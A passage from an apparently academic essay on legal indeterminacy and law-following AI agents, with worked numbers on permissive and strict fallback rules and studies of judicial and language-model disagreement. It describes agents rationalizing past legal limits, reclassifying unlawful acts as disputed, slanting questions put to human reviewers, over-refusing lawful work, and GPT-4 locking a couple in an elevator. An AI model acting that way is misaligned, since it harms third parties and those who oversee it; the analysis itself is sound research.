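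Judges can disagree about a case and still share criteria for deciding it. Two art historians may disagree about whether a painting dates from 1740 or 1780 while agreeing that a test of the pigment would settle it. Many legal disputes are like this, and in those Capps could say that one side has misjudged the evidence. Diamond's objection is stronger where judges disagree about what counts as evidence, such as whether a statute's purpose can outweigh its wording. Capps could still maintain that American legal practice contains a correct ranking of purpose and wording that nobody has been able to identify. If so, formalism still holds as a claim about what the law is, but a judge who had to rule on the herring boats could not use that ranking to decide who pays.

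## What each claim would do to a legal constraint on an AI agent

Kress asked whether unclear law deserves obedience without first trying to settle how unclear the law is. We can take the same approach to AI agents by supposing that an indeterminacy thesis is true and asking how far the law would still limit what an agent does. Hardly anyone who argued about these theses had AI in mind, so most of the answers are inferences from the theses, and only those attributed to a named writer come from the literature.

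An AI agent is under a legal constraint, in the sense used here, if it treats illegal actions as unavailable, just as a chess program never considers moving a rook diagonally. An agent that weighs the likely fine against the likely profit is not under a legal constraint in this sense, even if it usually decides to obey the law.

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, connects this difference to two views of law. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes proposed looking at law from the viewpoint of a "bad man" who cares only about what will happen to him. H. L. A. Hart thought that people in a healthy legal system also take an "internal point of view", using legal rules as standards for judging their own and others' conduct. Kolt doubts that punishment would control a very capable agent. Its developer might not want to build in penalties that cost money, it might be impossible to switch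 off, and its motives might be so unlike ours that threats would not deter it. Instilling the internal point of view would work better, but Kolt calls this "a tall order".

### Four requirements

If illegal actions are to be unavailable to an agent, four things have to be true:

1. The law excludes some actions that the agent could otherwise take.
2. The agent can tell which actions those are.
3. The exclusions stay in place long enough for the agent to follow them.
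4. The agent cannot argue its way past them.

Each of these conditions can fail while the others hold. A speed limit on a road without signs rules out some speeds, but a driver new to the road can't tell which. A limit that changed every ten seconds would be useless even with signs. And no limit constrains a driver in practice if he can always persuade himself that his trip is an emergency.

The list is an inference from the proposal's purpose. O'Keefe and colleagues come close to the second and fourth items when they ask how an agent should work out its obligations and how we could recognize a rationalization. The second and third items resemble conditions that the legal philosophers Lon Fuller and Joseph Raz set for the rule of law. Kolt applies those conditions to rules that AI agents might write.

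### One action or a hundred

Solum points out that underdetermined law still limits a judge. But if reasonable readings support both answers to "is this action legal?", the law does not limit an agent's choice about that action. It limits the agent only across the full range of actions the agent might take.

Kolt describes a founder who sets AI agents to work on a startup without supervision. One of them does market research by scraping websites, and Kolt asks whether it has complied with their terms of service. Suppose that this agent wants to know what competitors charge and has thought of 100 ways to find out. The numbers are invented:

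- 60 are lawful on every reasonable reading of the law, such as looking at a published price list.
- 25 are unlawful on every reasonable reading, such as logging in with a password stolen from a competitor's employee.
- 15 are disputed, such as using a customer's account on a site that has barred the agent.

A permissive agent takes any action that is lawful on at least one reasonable reading, so it has 75 to choose from. A strict agent takes only actions that are lawful on all of them, so it has 60. Neither will use the stolen password. The law therefore constrains both agents, although it doesn't settle whether any of the 15 actions on which the readings disagree is lawful. The designer chooses whether the agent is permissive or strict.

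### Why 15 disputed actions can dominate

The disputed actions make up 15% of the full list and 20% of the permissive agent's list, so that agent would choose one 20% of the time if it picked at random. But an agent picks whatever serves its goal best, and disputed actions will probably often serve that goal well, because competitors have already tried the obviously lawful ideas and cautious competitors have avoided the doubtful ones.

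Suppose that each clearly lawful action is worth between $0 and $100 and each disputed action between $0 and $110, with every amount in its range equally likely. The chance that at least one of the 15 disputed actions is worth more than $100, and so more than any clearly lawful action, is 1 − (100/110)^15, or about 76%. In the other 24% of cases, all 75 actions are equally likely to be worth the most, so the best action is a disputed one a fifth of the time. Altogether, the permissive agent chooses a disputed action about 81% of the time.

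| Highest possible value of a disputed action | How often the permissive agent chooses one |
|---|---|
| $100 | 20% |
| $105 | 62% |
| $110 | 81% |
| $120 | 95% |

With a $110 maximum, the permissive agent earns about $104 per task on average and the strict agent about $98. A gain of 6% is therefore enough to move most of the agent's conduct into the area where lawyers disagree. Strictness reduces earnings only slightly here because the agent has 60 lawful alternatives and some are nearly as good. It would reduce them far more in a task with only two or three alternatives.

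Kolt quotes a more dramatic version from the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines giving an AI all the world's financial information, all its laws, and the goal of "maximum profit legally". Schneier expects it to find novel hacks, including some that humans couldn't understand. Such an agent could avoid every clearly illegal action and still spend most of its time looking for gaps in the law.

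### If the strong thesis were true

On the strong thesis, every action is lawful on some acceptable reading and unlawful on another. The permissive agent could therefore take any of the 100 actions, including the one involving the stolen password, and give a respectable argument for it. The strict agent could take none of them. Even doing nothing would be illegal on some reading, because the law also requires people to do things, such as file tax returns. Giving the agent Hart's internal point of view would not help, since rules that it sincerely accepted would still allow everything.

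Holmes's approach, which is to predict what courts will do, does better. Singer and Yablon both thought that lawyers could predict decisions that doctrine did not determine, and Pi concludes that any regularities in decisions must have causes outside the law. If that is right, an agent could still learn that courts convict people who extort money from teenagers, and so treat extortion as unavailable. Most of the 25 unlawful actions in the example would probably stay off the list. O'Keefe and colleagues already lean towards having agents predict courts, and they cite Holmes's remark that a legal duty is "nothing but a prediction" of what a court will do. They add that prediction may be a sensible guide under uncertainty even if Holmes was wrong about what law is.

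But the constraint would no longer have the authority of law. One reason for an agent to follow law rather than a developer's values was that elected legislatures enact the law. If statutes do not explain how courts decide cases, the agent would be deferring to whatever does explain it, such as judges' politics or the customs of local merchants.

The strong thesis also makes it hard to say what the agent may use in its forecast. O'Keefe and colleagues want it to leave out improper influences, such as bribes and presidential pardons. Ordinarily we can separate proper influences from improper ones by asking which of them bear on what the law requires. Under the strong thesis none of them does, and an agent that ignored every non-legal influence would have nothing left to base a forecast on. Someone would have to tell it to count a judge's ideology but not a bribe, and that instruction could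 not come from the law.

Predicting court rulings also works only where a court will rule, and many rules binding the executive branch will probably never come before one. If the strong thesis were true, an agent doing government work under those rules would have neither law nor rulings to restrain it.

### If important cases were open

The important-case thesis looks nearly as damaging, because a constraint that held only in trivial matters would hardly be worth the trouble. O'Keefe and colleagues say it is much more important that agents refrain from murder than from jaywalking. Suppose that ten of the clearly lawful actions in the example and ten of the clearly unlawful ones are important, and that all twenty become disputed if the thesis is true. The permissive agent can then take 85 actions and the strict agent 50. The totals change little, but the permissive agent's ten new actions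 are likely to be the most harmful on the list, such as breaking into a hospital's network to read its contracts with suppliers.

However, the thesis does not necessarily have this effect. Under the thesis, more than one result fits the law, and results include sentences and remedies. The gang's extortion of the sixteen-year-old is an important case in which a judge could choose among several prison terms, but no reasonable reading of the law makes the extortion lawful. To damage the constraint, a critic would have to show that reasonable readings of the law differ on whether important actions are legal. Kairys's claim that legal norms do not lead to particular results could be true even if all reasonable readings agreed on which important actions are legal.

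In some fields the readings do differ on legality and the stakes are very high. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) gives the example of autonomous weapons. The laws of war forbid attacks that would harm civilians too much for the expected military advantage, but states have not found a formula for comparing the two. States also often regard the point at which a civilian's conduct makes him a lawful target as "largely undefinable". A weapon that obeyed the law would still have clear prohibitions to follow, such as the ban on deliberately attacking civilians who take no part in the fighting, but it would constantly face disputed questions, and people would die if it settled them badly.

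The litigated-case thesis is less of a threat to the constraint, since most of what an agent does will never reach a court. It would matter more for a permissive agent drawn to profitable disputes, because people are likely to sue over those.

### If politics could reverse the law

An agent needs only the law in force when it acts. The changeable-law thesis leaves that law intact, so the agents in the example still have 75 and 60 actions today. Similarly, an agent could have followed *Chevron* in 2023, as trial judges had to.

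Legal change causes more trouble for a plan that takes two years, or for an agent that has not checked the law since learning it in training. Kolt and colleagues count it as an advantage that a legal constraint changes whenever the law does, without anyone rewriting the agent's values. But someone still has to update the agent to reflect the change. Kolt and colleagues note that some methods respond to new laws better than others, and that altering an agent's standing instructions may cost much less than changing its training.

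The thesis becomes more serious once agents help change the law. Kolt reports that a Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023, that the United Arab Emirates has indicated it will do so nationally, and that the US Department of Transportation reportedly plans something similar for regulations. Kolt suggests that an agent with a say in cryptocurrency rules might write lenient ones that leave it and other agents freer to trade online. An agent that cannot argue its way past a rule might then be able to get the rule repealed. People often lobby for new laws, and an agent that obeyed the old rule until its repeal would still be following the law. But the law's exclusions would increasingly depend on the agents they were supposed to limit.

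This also weakens Solum's reply to Gordon, which set aside changes in the law that were too unlikely to affect what anyone does. On Rasulov's account, groups of lawyers need years of briefs and articles to make a settled rule look open. Agents can produce these far faster. Judges would still have to accept the arguments, but some changes that were only imaginable in 1987 may become likely enough to plan for. Kolt adds that agents might produce new rules so quickly that people could not know what the law was at a given time.

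Agents could also respond too quickly when a court reinterprets a statute. Lawyers read the opinion, argue about how far it goes and advise their clients over the following months, whereas agents might all switch at once. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about a system in which one trial judge could change the interpretation for every law-following agent in the country, because it would magnify the judge's mistakes and expose the judge to pressure from anyone with an interest in the agents' behaviour. They suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of trial judges chosen at random from around the country, modelled on the three-judge panels that hear certain election cases. A panel would make eccentric rulings less likely, but every agent would still switch at the same time.

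### If nobody could know the answer

Suppose there is a right answer about whether each of the 15 disputed actions is lawful. Eight are lawful and seven are not, but nobody can be justified in saying which. The law now excludes 32 actions, and the agent can identify 25 of them. The agent is in the same position as if there were no right answer about the 15, because it can't be guided by an answer that nobody can know. Whether Capps is correct that the law hardly ever lacks a right answer therefore matters less to an agent than one might expect.

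If the right answer to every legal question were unknowable, the law would exclude some actions, but the agent could not identify any of them, so it would be no better off than under the strong thesis. Prediction would again preserve part of the constraint, since we can know how courts rule without knowing whether they are right.

Whether a legal question has a right answer does affect what we mean by the chance that an action is illegal. If it has one, a 5% chance of illegality can mean a 5% chance that the right answer is "illegal". If it has none, the 5% has to refer to something else, such as how likely a court is to rule against the agent. An engineer who tells an agent to avoid actions that are "more than 5% likely to be illegal" has to specify which meaning applies, at least in disputed cases.

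A very capable agent might also claim to see legal answers that people cannot, and declare seven particular actions illegal for reasons no lawyer can follow. Kolt worries about judicial opinions written by such agents, because law that people cannot understand cannot guide them. The same problem would arise when an agent reasoned about its own duties. The agent might be right, but nobody could tell whether it had found the correct answer, made a mistake, or invented an excuse for leaving the other eight actions available.

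### Who decides which readings are reasonable

These totals assume a fixed line between disputed actions and clearly unlawful ones. The line depends on which readings competent lawyers would accept as arguable, and an agent working towards a goal has a reason to move it so that more actions count as disputed. Yablon thought that a practised advocate could always find some authority to call controlling. If the research agent reclassifies ten of the 25 unlawful actions as disputed, its permissive version has 85 actions available, although the law has not changed.

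Kolt and colleagues suggest adapting rules that the legal profession already applies to itself. Lawyers may not make frivolous claims, and judges avoid readings of a statute that lead to absurd results. Both rules would catch some bad arguments, but neither was designed for someone who acts on an argument without waiting for a reply. For example, the American Bar Association's model rule on frivolous claims lets a lawyer argue in good faith for changing the law. That is sensible in a courtroom, where an opponent answers the argument and a judge rules on it, but an agent that acts on its own argument has neither check.

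The rule against absurd readings can even loosen a constraint. In *United States v. Kirby* (1868), a sheriff was prosecuted under a statute against obstructing the mail after he arrested a mail carrier wanted for murder. The Supreme Court held that the statute did not apply to him because Congress could not have intended such an absurd result. The decision seems right, but it allowed conduct that the words of the statute forbade. An AI agent with a strong interest in the outcome might judge many prohibitions absurd and conclude that they do not apply to it.

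Designers could instead let a person or another AI system with no stake in the task decide which readings are reasonable. They could also test whether the agent reads a statute the same way when the reading hurts its user as when it helps. Failing this test would not prove bad faith, because an agent that is merely inconsistent would fail it too.

### Choosing a fallback rule

Wherever the line is drawn, some actions will be disputed, and the agent needs a fallback rule for them. The two extreme rules are to forbid all disputed actions and to permit them all. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss having the agent follow its own judgment or predict how a court would rule, and they expect agents to consult human lawyers in some hard cases.

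| Fallback rule | Which of the 15 disputed actions the agent takes | Actions available |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the best reading | Those it judges lawful | 60 to 75 |
| Follow the predicted ruling | Those it expects a court to allow | 60 to 75 |
| Refuse arguable illegality | None | 60 |
| Refuse only clear illegality | Any of them | 75 |
| Ask a person | Those the person approves | 60 to 75, after a delay |

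An agent that follows the best reading of the law can act at once, even on questions that no court will ever hear. O'Keefe and colleagues see a danger in eccentric readings, and that danger grows if agents share them. Kolt expects most agents to run on a handful of underlying models, so an oddity in one model would turn up in the legal judgments of agents that look unrelated. Human lawyers with eccentric views would at least differ from one another. The designer also has to decide how much weight to give a statute's wording relative to its purpose. Lawfare points out that many legal rules divide benefits between groups such as consumers and corporations, so this technical-looking choice could shift money from one group to the other on a large scale.

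An agent that follows the predicted ruling defers to an institution with authority, and people can check its forecasts when courts rule. But it treats a 51% chance of winning as permission unless someone sets a higher bar. Its evidence is also incomplete because, as Lawfare notes, judges often deliberately leave part of the reasoning behind a decision out of their opinions. For executive-branch questions that no court will hear, the agent could predict the view of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which usually exercises the president's power to interpret the law for the executive branch. The executive would then define the limits on its own agents. But agents that refused to accept the president's interpretation might intrude on the president's authority, a question O'Keefe and colleagues leave open.

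### The price of never risking illegality

An agent that refuses every action that might be illegal can end up refusing many lawful ones. Suppose it considers 1,000 actions, each with a 5% chance of being illegal. If it takes them all, it will break the law about 50 times, while refusing them all means giving up about 950 lawful actions. Refusing is worthwhile only if the average illegal action does more than 19 times as much harm as the average lawful one does good. That is easy to believe about actions that might kill someone, but not about sending a marketing email an hour too late.

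O'Keefe and colleagues ask when an agent should be able to take an action it predicts may be unlawful, and answer "probably not 'never'", at least for some laws. Kolt and colleagues list formal guarantees of compliance as an alternative to probabilistic ones. A formal guarantee might be possible for some clear prohibitions, but not for an action whose legality is in dispute.

Unlike the AI henchman, which also weighs consequences, this agent refuses to do anything it knows to be illegal, and weighs harms only when it does not know whether an act is legal. This constraint is still looser than the chess program's, and an agent could exploit it by exaggerating its uncertainty.

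The figure of 50 illegal actions is an average, and the actual number can be much higher. If the 1,000 actions raise 1,000 unrelated legal questions, the number of illegal ones will almost certainly be near 50. If they all raise the same question, such as whether a shopping agent may use a customer's login, there is a 95% chance that none is illegal and a 5% chance that all of them are. Actions by agents that share a model and a task will often raise the same question.

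Refusing can hurt people too. An autonomous weapon that wrongly refused to engage a lawful target could endanger the soldiers relying on it, according to Lawfare. Strict agents would also give a great deal of power to anyone with a plausible legal complaint. Amazon told Perplexity that its shopping agent could not enter the site, and it was at least arguable that entering was a crime. A strict agent would have stopped there, and would have stayed away even after the appeals court lifted the ban, because the reading that made entry a crime was still reasonable. If every agent behaved like this, fewer disputes would reach the courts and the law would stay unclear for longer. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop.

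An agent that refuses only clear illegality avoids all of these drawbacks, and it would still have refused to extort money from the sixteen-year-old. This permissive approach resembles the rule of lenity, except that lenity gives one defendant the benefit of the doubt after the event, while the agent gives it to itself in advance, every time. When disputed actions pay slightly better, the agent may choose them four times out of five, and other people bear the harm if its reading of the law is wrong.

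### Asking a person

Referral to a person is attractive because it puts a human behind the decision, but it is slow. If an agent sent 1,000 questions to a lawyer who spent ten minutes on each, the lawyer would need about 167 hours, or four working weeks. O'Keefe and colleagues, quoted in Lawfare, say that consulting lawyers on every legal question would "dramatically decrease" an agent's efficiency and make the proposal much less attractive. The research agent in the example, though, would need to ask about only 15 of its 100 actions, and perhaps only about its top one or two choices.

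A lawyer cannot find an answer that does not exist or that nobody can know. The agent would still get a decision from someone who can take responsibility for it, which may be worth having. But asking its own user for permission is no safeguard when the user is the one who wants to do wrong, just as the gang would have approved the extortion. The agent also writes the description that the lawyer reads. Kelman showed how much can depend on where a story starts, and an agent that wanted a particular answer could start the story at a point that favors it.

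Designers can combine these rules. For example, an agent could be strict about actions that might kill someone, be permissive about trivial ones, and ask about the rest. This fits O'Keefe and colleagues' view that some laws matter much more than others, and it limits how many questions the agent asks. But no fallback rule helps when the agent misclassifies an action. If it mistakes a clearly unlawful action for a clearly lawful one, it will not predict a ruling or ask anyone.

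## How often judges disagree when the law is the same

In the earlier example, we assumed without evidence that 15 of the research agent's 100 actions were disputed. Court decisions could provide a better estimate, since many judges apply the same statutes and their decisions are recorded. However, judges see an unusual selection of disputes, and they can disagree for reasons unrelated to unclear law.

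### Votes and reversals at the Supreme Court

The US Supreme Court was unanimous in 42% of its decisions in the 2024–25 term (Truscott and Feldman, *Download the SCOTUSblog Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term*), down from about half two years earlier (The Washington Times, 2025). More than half of the first 46 decisions of the 2025–26 term were unanimous, but a dozen cases were still to come on June 23, and the biggest cases, which the Court decides last, are rarely unanimous (KION, *It's a 6-3 Supreme Court*, 2026).

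Most divided votes did not follow party lines. In 2024–25 the six Republican appointees outvoted the three Democratic appointees in 9% of all cases, or about one in six of the divided cases.

Justice Neil Gorsuch said in May 2026 that the Supreme Court justices are unanimous about 40% of the time on questions that had divided the lower courts. He meant this as praise, but it also shows that a unanimous vote is weak evidence that a question was easy. Some of the lower-court judges may have made a mistake, or the law may have supported both answers and the justices happened to prefer the same one.

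Reversal rates are even easier to misread, because the justices have less reason to take a case if they think the lower court got it right. In 2024–25 the Supreme Court reversed every decision it reviewed from the First, Fourth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits, and ten of thirteen from the Fifth, according to SCOTUSblog's *Stat Pack for the 2024-25 Term* (2025). The Ninth Circuit decides thousands of appeals a year and its 100% rate comes from four cases, so the rate doesn't show that its ruling in the Amazon case is almost certainly wrong.

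### Why clear cases stay out of court

Priest and Klein argue that people mainly litigate unpredictable disputes because they tend to settle predictable ones. Suppose a shop sues the company behind a shopping agent for $100,000, and a trial would cost each side $15,000. If the law plainly favours the shop, lawyers on both sides might put its chance of winning at 95%. The shop would then expect to gain $80,000 from a trial after costs, and the company would expect to lose $110,000. Any settlement between those amounts would leave both better off than a trial, so they will probably settle.

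Now suppose the law is unclear, and each side is optimistic. The shop's lawyer gives the shop a 70% chance of winning, and the company's lawyer gives it 35%. The shop will not accept less than $55,000 and the company will not pay more than $50,000, so they go to trial. With these costs, the two sides go to trial only if the shop's estimate exceeds the company's by more than 30 percentage points. Lawyers are much more likely to be that far apart when the law is unclear or when they disagree about the facts.

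This can greatly distort a sample of court cases. Suppose the law leaves 50 of 1,000 disputes open. If 40% of the open disputes and 2% of the clear ones end in a judgment, the courts decide 20 open cases and 19 clear ones. Someone who read every judgment would conclude that the law was open in about half of all disputes, rather than 5%. The litigated-case thesis could therefore be true of a legal system in which the law is clear in almost all disputes.

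The federal appeals judge Frank Easterbrook thinks the Supreme Court would stay divided whoever sat on it, because of how cases are selected. If President Obama had replaced all the conservative justices at once, Easterbrook argues, the new Court would have found many of the old 5–4 cases easy and decided them 9–0. Lawyers would have stopped bringing those cases and brought others that divided the new justices. Similarly, in chess tournaments that match players of equal strength, both beginners and grandmasters win about half their games, so the win rate doesn't measure how good they are.

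Selection also undermines statistics that suggest ideological splits are rare. Ethan Leib and Nora Donnelly counted 87 Supreme Court cases about interpreting statutes over three terms and found that only 10 produced the expected ideological split. Vladeck's *Bonus 48* discusses their count as an example of selection bias. The justices' choice of cases affects both how many divide them and how many divide them along ideological lines.

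Federal appeals courts have to take the appeals that losing parties bring, but *Invisible Adjudication* (2018) reports that they designate nearly 90% of their decisions as "unpublished", which means that those decisions do not count as precedent. One circuit publishes less than 4% of its decisions. Judges tend to publish when they think a decision adds something to the law, so a researcher who counts dissents only in published opinions will probably overestimate how often judges disagree.

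But researchers can also underestimate disagreement. Appeals judges normally sit in panels of three, and *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals* concludes that they often vote with their colleagues just because the other two agree. A unanimous panel may therefore include a judge who would have decided the case differently if sitting alone. In abortion and death penalty cases, however, judges voted according to their convictions regardless of who else was on the panel. In criminal appeals and in disputes over federalism or the taking of private property, Republican and Democratic appointees voted essentially alike.

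### What two grant rates reveal

Some of these problems don't arise in courts that assign each case at random to a single judge. No two judges decide the same case, but their caseloads should be similar, so large differences in their results must come from the judges. Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, works out how much disagreement such differences imply.

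Suppose one judge grants 30% of asylum claims and another grants 60%, and that both decide the same 100 claims. If the lenient judge grants all 30 claims that the stricter judge grants, the judges disagree about the lenient judge's other 30 grants. If they grant none of the same claims, they disagree about 30 + 60 = 90. So they disagree in at least 30% and at most 90% of cases.

For any two grant rates p and q, the limits are:

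- at least |p − q|
- at most p + q or 2 − p − q, whichever is smaller

The expression 2 − p − q applies when the rates add up to more than 100%, because the judges must then grant some of the same claims. The range can be wide, since two judges who each grant half of all claims might agree on every claim or on none.

Fischman checks the method on two Supreme Court justices, whose votes in the same cases are public. From 2000 to 2009, Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62%. Those rates imply a disagreement rate between 33% and 91%. The actual rate was 41%, with Ginsburg taking the more liberal side in 37% of all cases and Thomas in 4%.

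That 4% matters because it adds to the disagreement while narrowing the gap between the two justices' rates. If the usually stricter judge is the lenient one in a share x of the disagreements, the total disagreement is |p − q| / (1 − 2x). For the two asylum judges:

| Share of disagreements in which the stricter judge grants the claim | How often the judges disagree |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 10% | 37.5% |
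| 25% | 60% |
| 33.3% | 90% |

The gap between two asylum judges' grant rates equals their rate of disagreement only if the judge who grants less often is at least as strict in every case. BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?* (2026) describes Henrik Sigstad's study of more than 2,900 cases in Norway, Brazil and the United States in which several judges voted on the same defendant. In up to half of the disagreements, the judge who was generally more lenient wanted the harsher outcome. For example, a judge may be tough on drug offences and lenient with white-collar criminals. Asylum judges may not behave like this, but the possibility that they do is a good reason not to treat the gap between their grant rates as an estimate of how often they disagree.

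### Asylum claims in New York

US law lets people claim asylum if they have a "well-founded fear of persecution" for reasons such as religion or political opinion. Fischman examined 2,593 claims that Chinese applicants brought in New York's immigration court in 2003. He limited the sample to one nationality, court and year so that each judge would have a comparable mix of claims. He left out people who first sought asylum while the government was trying to deport them, since many were in detention and the court may not have assigned their cases at random. He counted abandoned claims as denials because applicants gave up more often when they had a strict judge.

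Among the 27 judges who decided at least 50 of these claims, one granted 2% and another granted 89%. The rest were spread fairly evenly in between. Fischman calculates that two randomly chosen judges would disagree about a randomly chosen claim at least 27% of the time and perhaps as much as 52%.

An AI agent would have predicted this court's ruling on a claim much more accurately if it had known the judge's name. But a rule that makes the same act legal before one judge and illegal before another gives the agent little guidance on how to act, especially if it has to act before a judge is assigned.

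These figures do not establish how often the law was open. When two judges disagree about a claim, either the law allows both answers or one judge is wrong. Take the judges who grant 30% and 60% again. If every claim has one right answer, their average error rate is at least 15%. If neither judge ever makes a mistake, the law must leave at least 30% of claims open. There are also combinations, such as 10% open claims and an error rate of at least 10%. Fischman calculates the equivalent trade-off for the New York court:

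| Share of claims that are open | Lowest possible share of wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 84% | 0% |

Dworkin, who thought nearly every case has a right answer, would have to accept something close to the first row, with at least a fifth of the decisions wrong. Someone who thinks law is only whatever courts decide cannot say that a court got the law wrong, and so would have to accept the last row. The data don't show which view is right, but they do rule out the view that nearly all of these claims had a clear answer and judges nearly always found it.

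What reformers should do depends on why judges disagree. Jaya Ramji-Nogales and two co-authors, who had earlier documented the disparities, recommended better training for immigration judges and closer review by appeals courts. That makes sense if the judges are making mistakes. Stephen Legomsky expected only marginal improvements, partly because he thought many of the claims have no single right answer. If Legomsky is right, it is unclear why an appeals court should decide those claims instead of an immigration judge.

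Fischman's sense of "open" is also broader than the one used in the debate about legal indeterminacy. Immigration judges decide whether to believe the applicant as well as what the statute means, and some are much more suspicious than others. A claim can therefore be open because reasonable people could disagree about whether the applicant is lying. This kind of disagreement matters less for an AI agent deciding whether to log in to a website, since the agent usually knows what it is about to do.

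Some disagreement may be noise. Norris models judges who see the strength of each claim with some error, and uses claims that one judge screened before another heard them to separate how lenient a judge is from how inconsistent. Two judges who agreed completely about the law and applied the same standard could still reach different results if one misjudged the strength of a claim.

Selection explains less of the disagreement here than in ordinary lawsuits, because an applicant can't settle with the government for a partial grant of asylum. But these claims reached the court only after the government had turned down an initial application, so many of the strongest claims had probably succeeded already. Judges can still disagree when the parties have not picked out the hard disputes. At most 16% of these claims would have had the same result before every judge in the sample.

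The law review article *Empirical Doctrine* argues that no imaginable empirical method could measure how determinate legal doctrine is. Fischman's results partly support this, because even unlimited data about grant rates would leave every combination in the table possible. But the data can still rule out other combinations, which is useful. If the 27 judges had all granted between 40% and 45% of claims, the data would have been compatible with a court that was almost always right about settled law.

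### Changing the law while keeping the case the same

Fischman suggests narrowing the range by asking many judges about the same case. The usual objection is that judges answering a questionnaire hear no lawyers, write no opinion and affect no real person. Some recent experiments reduce this problem by giving judges realistic documents and nearly an hour to read them. Experimenters can also randomly assign which law each judge applies and keep everything else the same, which is rarely possible in real courts.

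Spamann and Klöhn recruited 32 US federal judges for *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016). Each judge spent 55 minutes on an appeal adapted from a real case before an international tribunal, with briefs focused on one easily understandable legal issue. The experimenters independently varied a weak precedent and legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more.

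The professors were wrong. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal considerations and policy, but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. This is rather like the mechanism that Solum said critical scholars had failed to develop, in which judges sincerely report following the law when something else explains their decisions. (The judges may also have known what moved them and left it out.)

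However, the experiment was small, with about 16 judges for each defendant, so the gap is roughly seven people. An experiment this size could easily have missed the effect of a precedent that swayed one judge in five. The precedent was also deliberately weak, so a judge who ignored it may have made no legal mistake. The result is good evidence that sympathy can influence a judge when the law leaves room for it, but not that a judge would ignore a clear statute.

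Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, tested the law's influence more directly by giving 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. They varied the content of the law, whether it took the form of a rule or a standard, and how sympathetic the parties were. They registered their plan in advance so that they could not choose a favourable analysis later. They found "at best weak evidence" that the law mattered or that rules constrained judges more than standards did, and no evidence that sympathy mattered.

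An experiment of this size would often miss a considerable difference between how much rules and standards constrain judges, so its result is only weak evidence against Kennedy's contrast between certain rules and flexible standards. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on the law's overall effect is about 25 percentage points either way, if around half the judges favour each side. Testing whether rules constrain more than standards means comparing four groups of about 15 judges, which increases the margin to about 50 points.

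Larger experiments would help, but federal judges are busy and there are not many of them. Law students would be easier to recruit. Unfortunately, Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, found that the two groups behave in opposite ways. They compared 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite US law schools on the same case. Sympathy was strongly associated with the judges' decisions and the law was not, while for students it was the reverse. Perhaps students treat the case as an exam, in which they earn marks for applying the precedent. (Researchers have also tried language models on judges' cases.)

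### Ideology and statutes

Critical legal scholars worried mostly about political bias, which is different from sympathy for a defendant. In *'Ideology' or 'Situation Sense'?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2015) gave problems about interpreting statutes to 253 sitting judges and 800 members of the public. In one problem, participants had to decide whether people who left reusable water containers in a desert had littered. Some read that the water was for migrants crossing the border illegally, and others that it was for construction workers.

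Kahan and colleagues found that judges were as culturally divided as the public on issues such as climate change and legalizing marijuana, but unlike the public, they did not follow those divisions when answering legal problems. Practising lawyers resembled the judges, while law students were almost as biased as the public. The researchers conclude that legal training and experience protect people from this bias when they reason about law. Llewellyn called experienced lawyers' trained feel for how a case should come out "situation sense".

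This result can be consistent with the comparison of students and judges, in which the students looked more legalistic, because the experiments tested different things. A judge might put aside a dislike of illegal immigration when reading a littering statute and still be more lenient toward a defendant who seems decent. Kahan and colleagues also tested far more judges, which makes their failure to find an effect more informative.

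But judges can disagree often even without any ideological bias. Suppose 60% of conservative judges and 60% of liberal judges call the water containers litter. Ideology then has no effect, yet two randomly chosen judges disagree 48% of the time. Kahan's experiment is evidence about why judges differ, and is compatible with frequent disagreement about what the statute means.

It also leaves open how judges see facts. In an earlier experiment described by the Cultural Cognition Project, ordinary people acted as jurors and judged whether protesters had intimidated others. They were more inclined to see intimidation if the protesters' message offended their own values. A judge who reads the statute neutrally could still reach a biased result by finding the facts in a biased way, much as Kelman suspected.

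The cases used in experiments are not typical either. To detect the effect of a precedent or a defendant's character, experimenters need a case that judges could decide either way, because a case that every judge decides alike cannot reveal any effect. Federal judges' time is also too valuable to use on easy cases.

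## How consistently language models apply the same legal text

Language models, which underlie chatbots and most AI agents, can answer the same legal question thousands of times for very little money, while federal judges can only occasionally spare an hour for an experiment. The models' answers are also more direct evidence about law-following AI than judges' answers are, because an agent that has to decide what is legal will probably use a language model to do it. Researchers have kept a legal text fixed while changing the model, the wording of the question, or the instructions for interpreting the text. If the answer changes, the text alone did not determine it, though the cause may be a flaw in the model rather than in the text.

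### Five models and 56 rules

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, was told to operate an elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. These laws forbid a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. A couple wanted to go to the lobby, apparently unaware that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown. GPT-4 shut the doors and locked the couple in. When the researchers told it that some time had passed, it let them out, on the grounds that confinement now risked doing more harm than good.

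For their main experiment, they took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023, a list of principles for training its model Claude. The original rules are used to choose between two possible replies, for example by picking the one that most supports freedom and equality. They rewrote each rule as a duty that a single reply could meet or breach, such as "Your response must support and encourage freedom". They then showed five models real conversations between people and a chatbot, and asked whether the chatbot's reply complied with a rule, yes or no. The models were two versions of Alibaba's Qwen, two versions of Google's Gemma, and one version of Meta's Llama, all from 2024 or 2025.

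For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of these rules, there was disagreement in more than 85% of the conversations. One required the reply to recognize a right to equality, and the other required it to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

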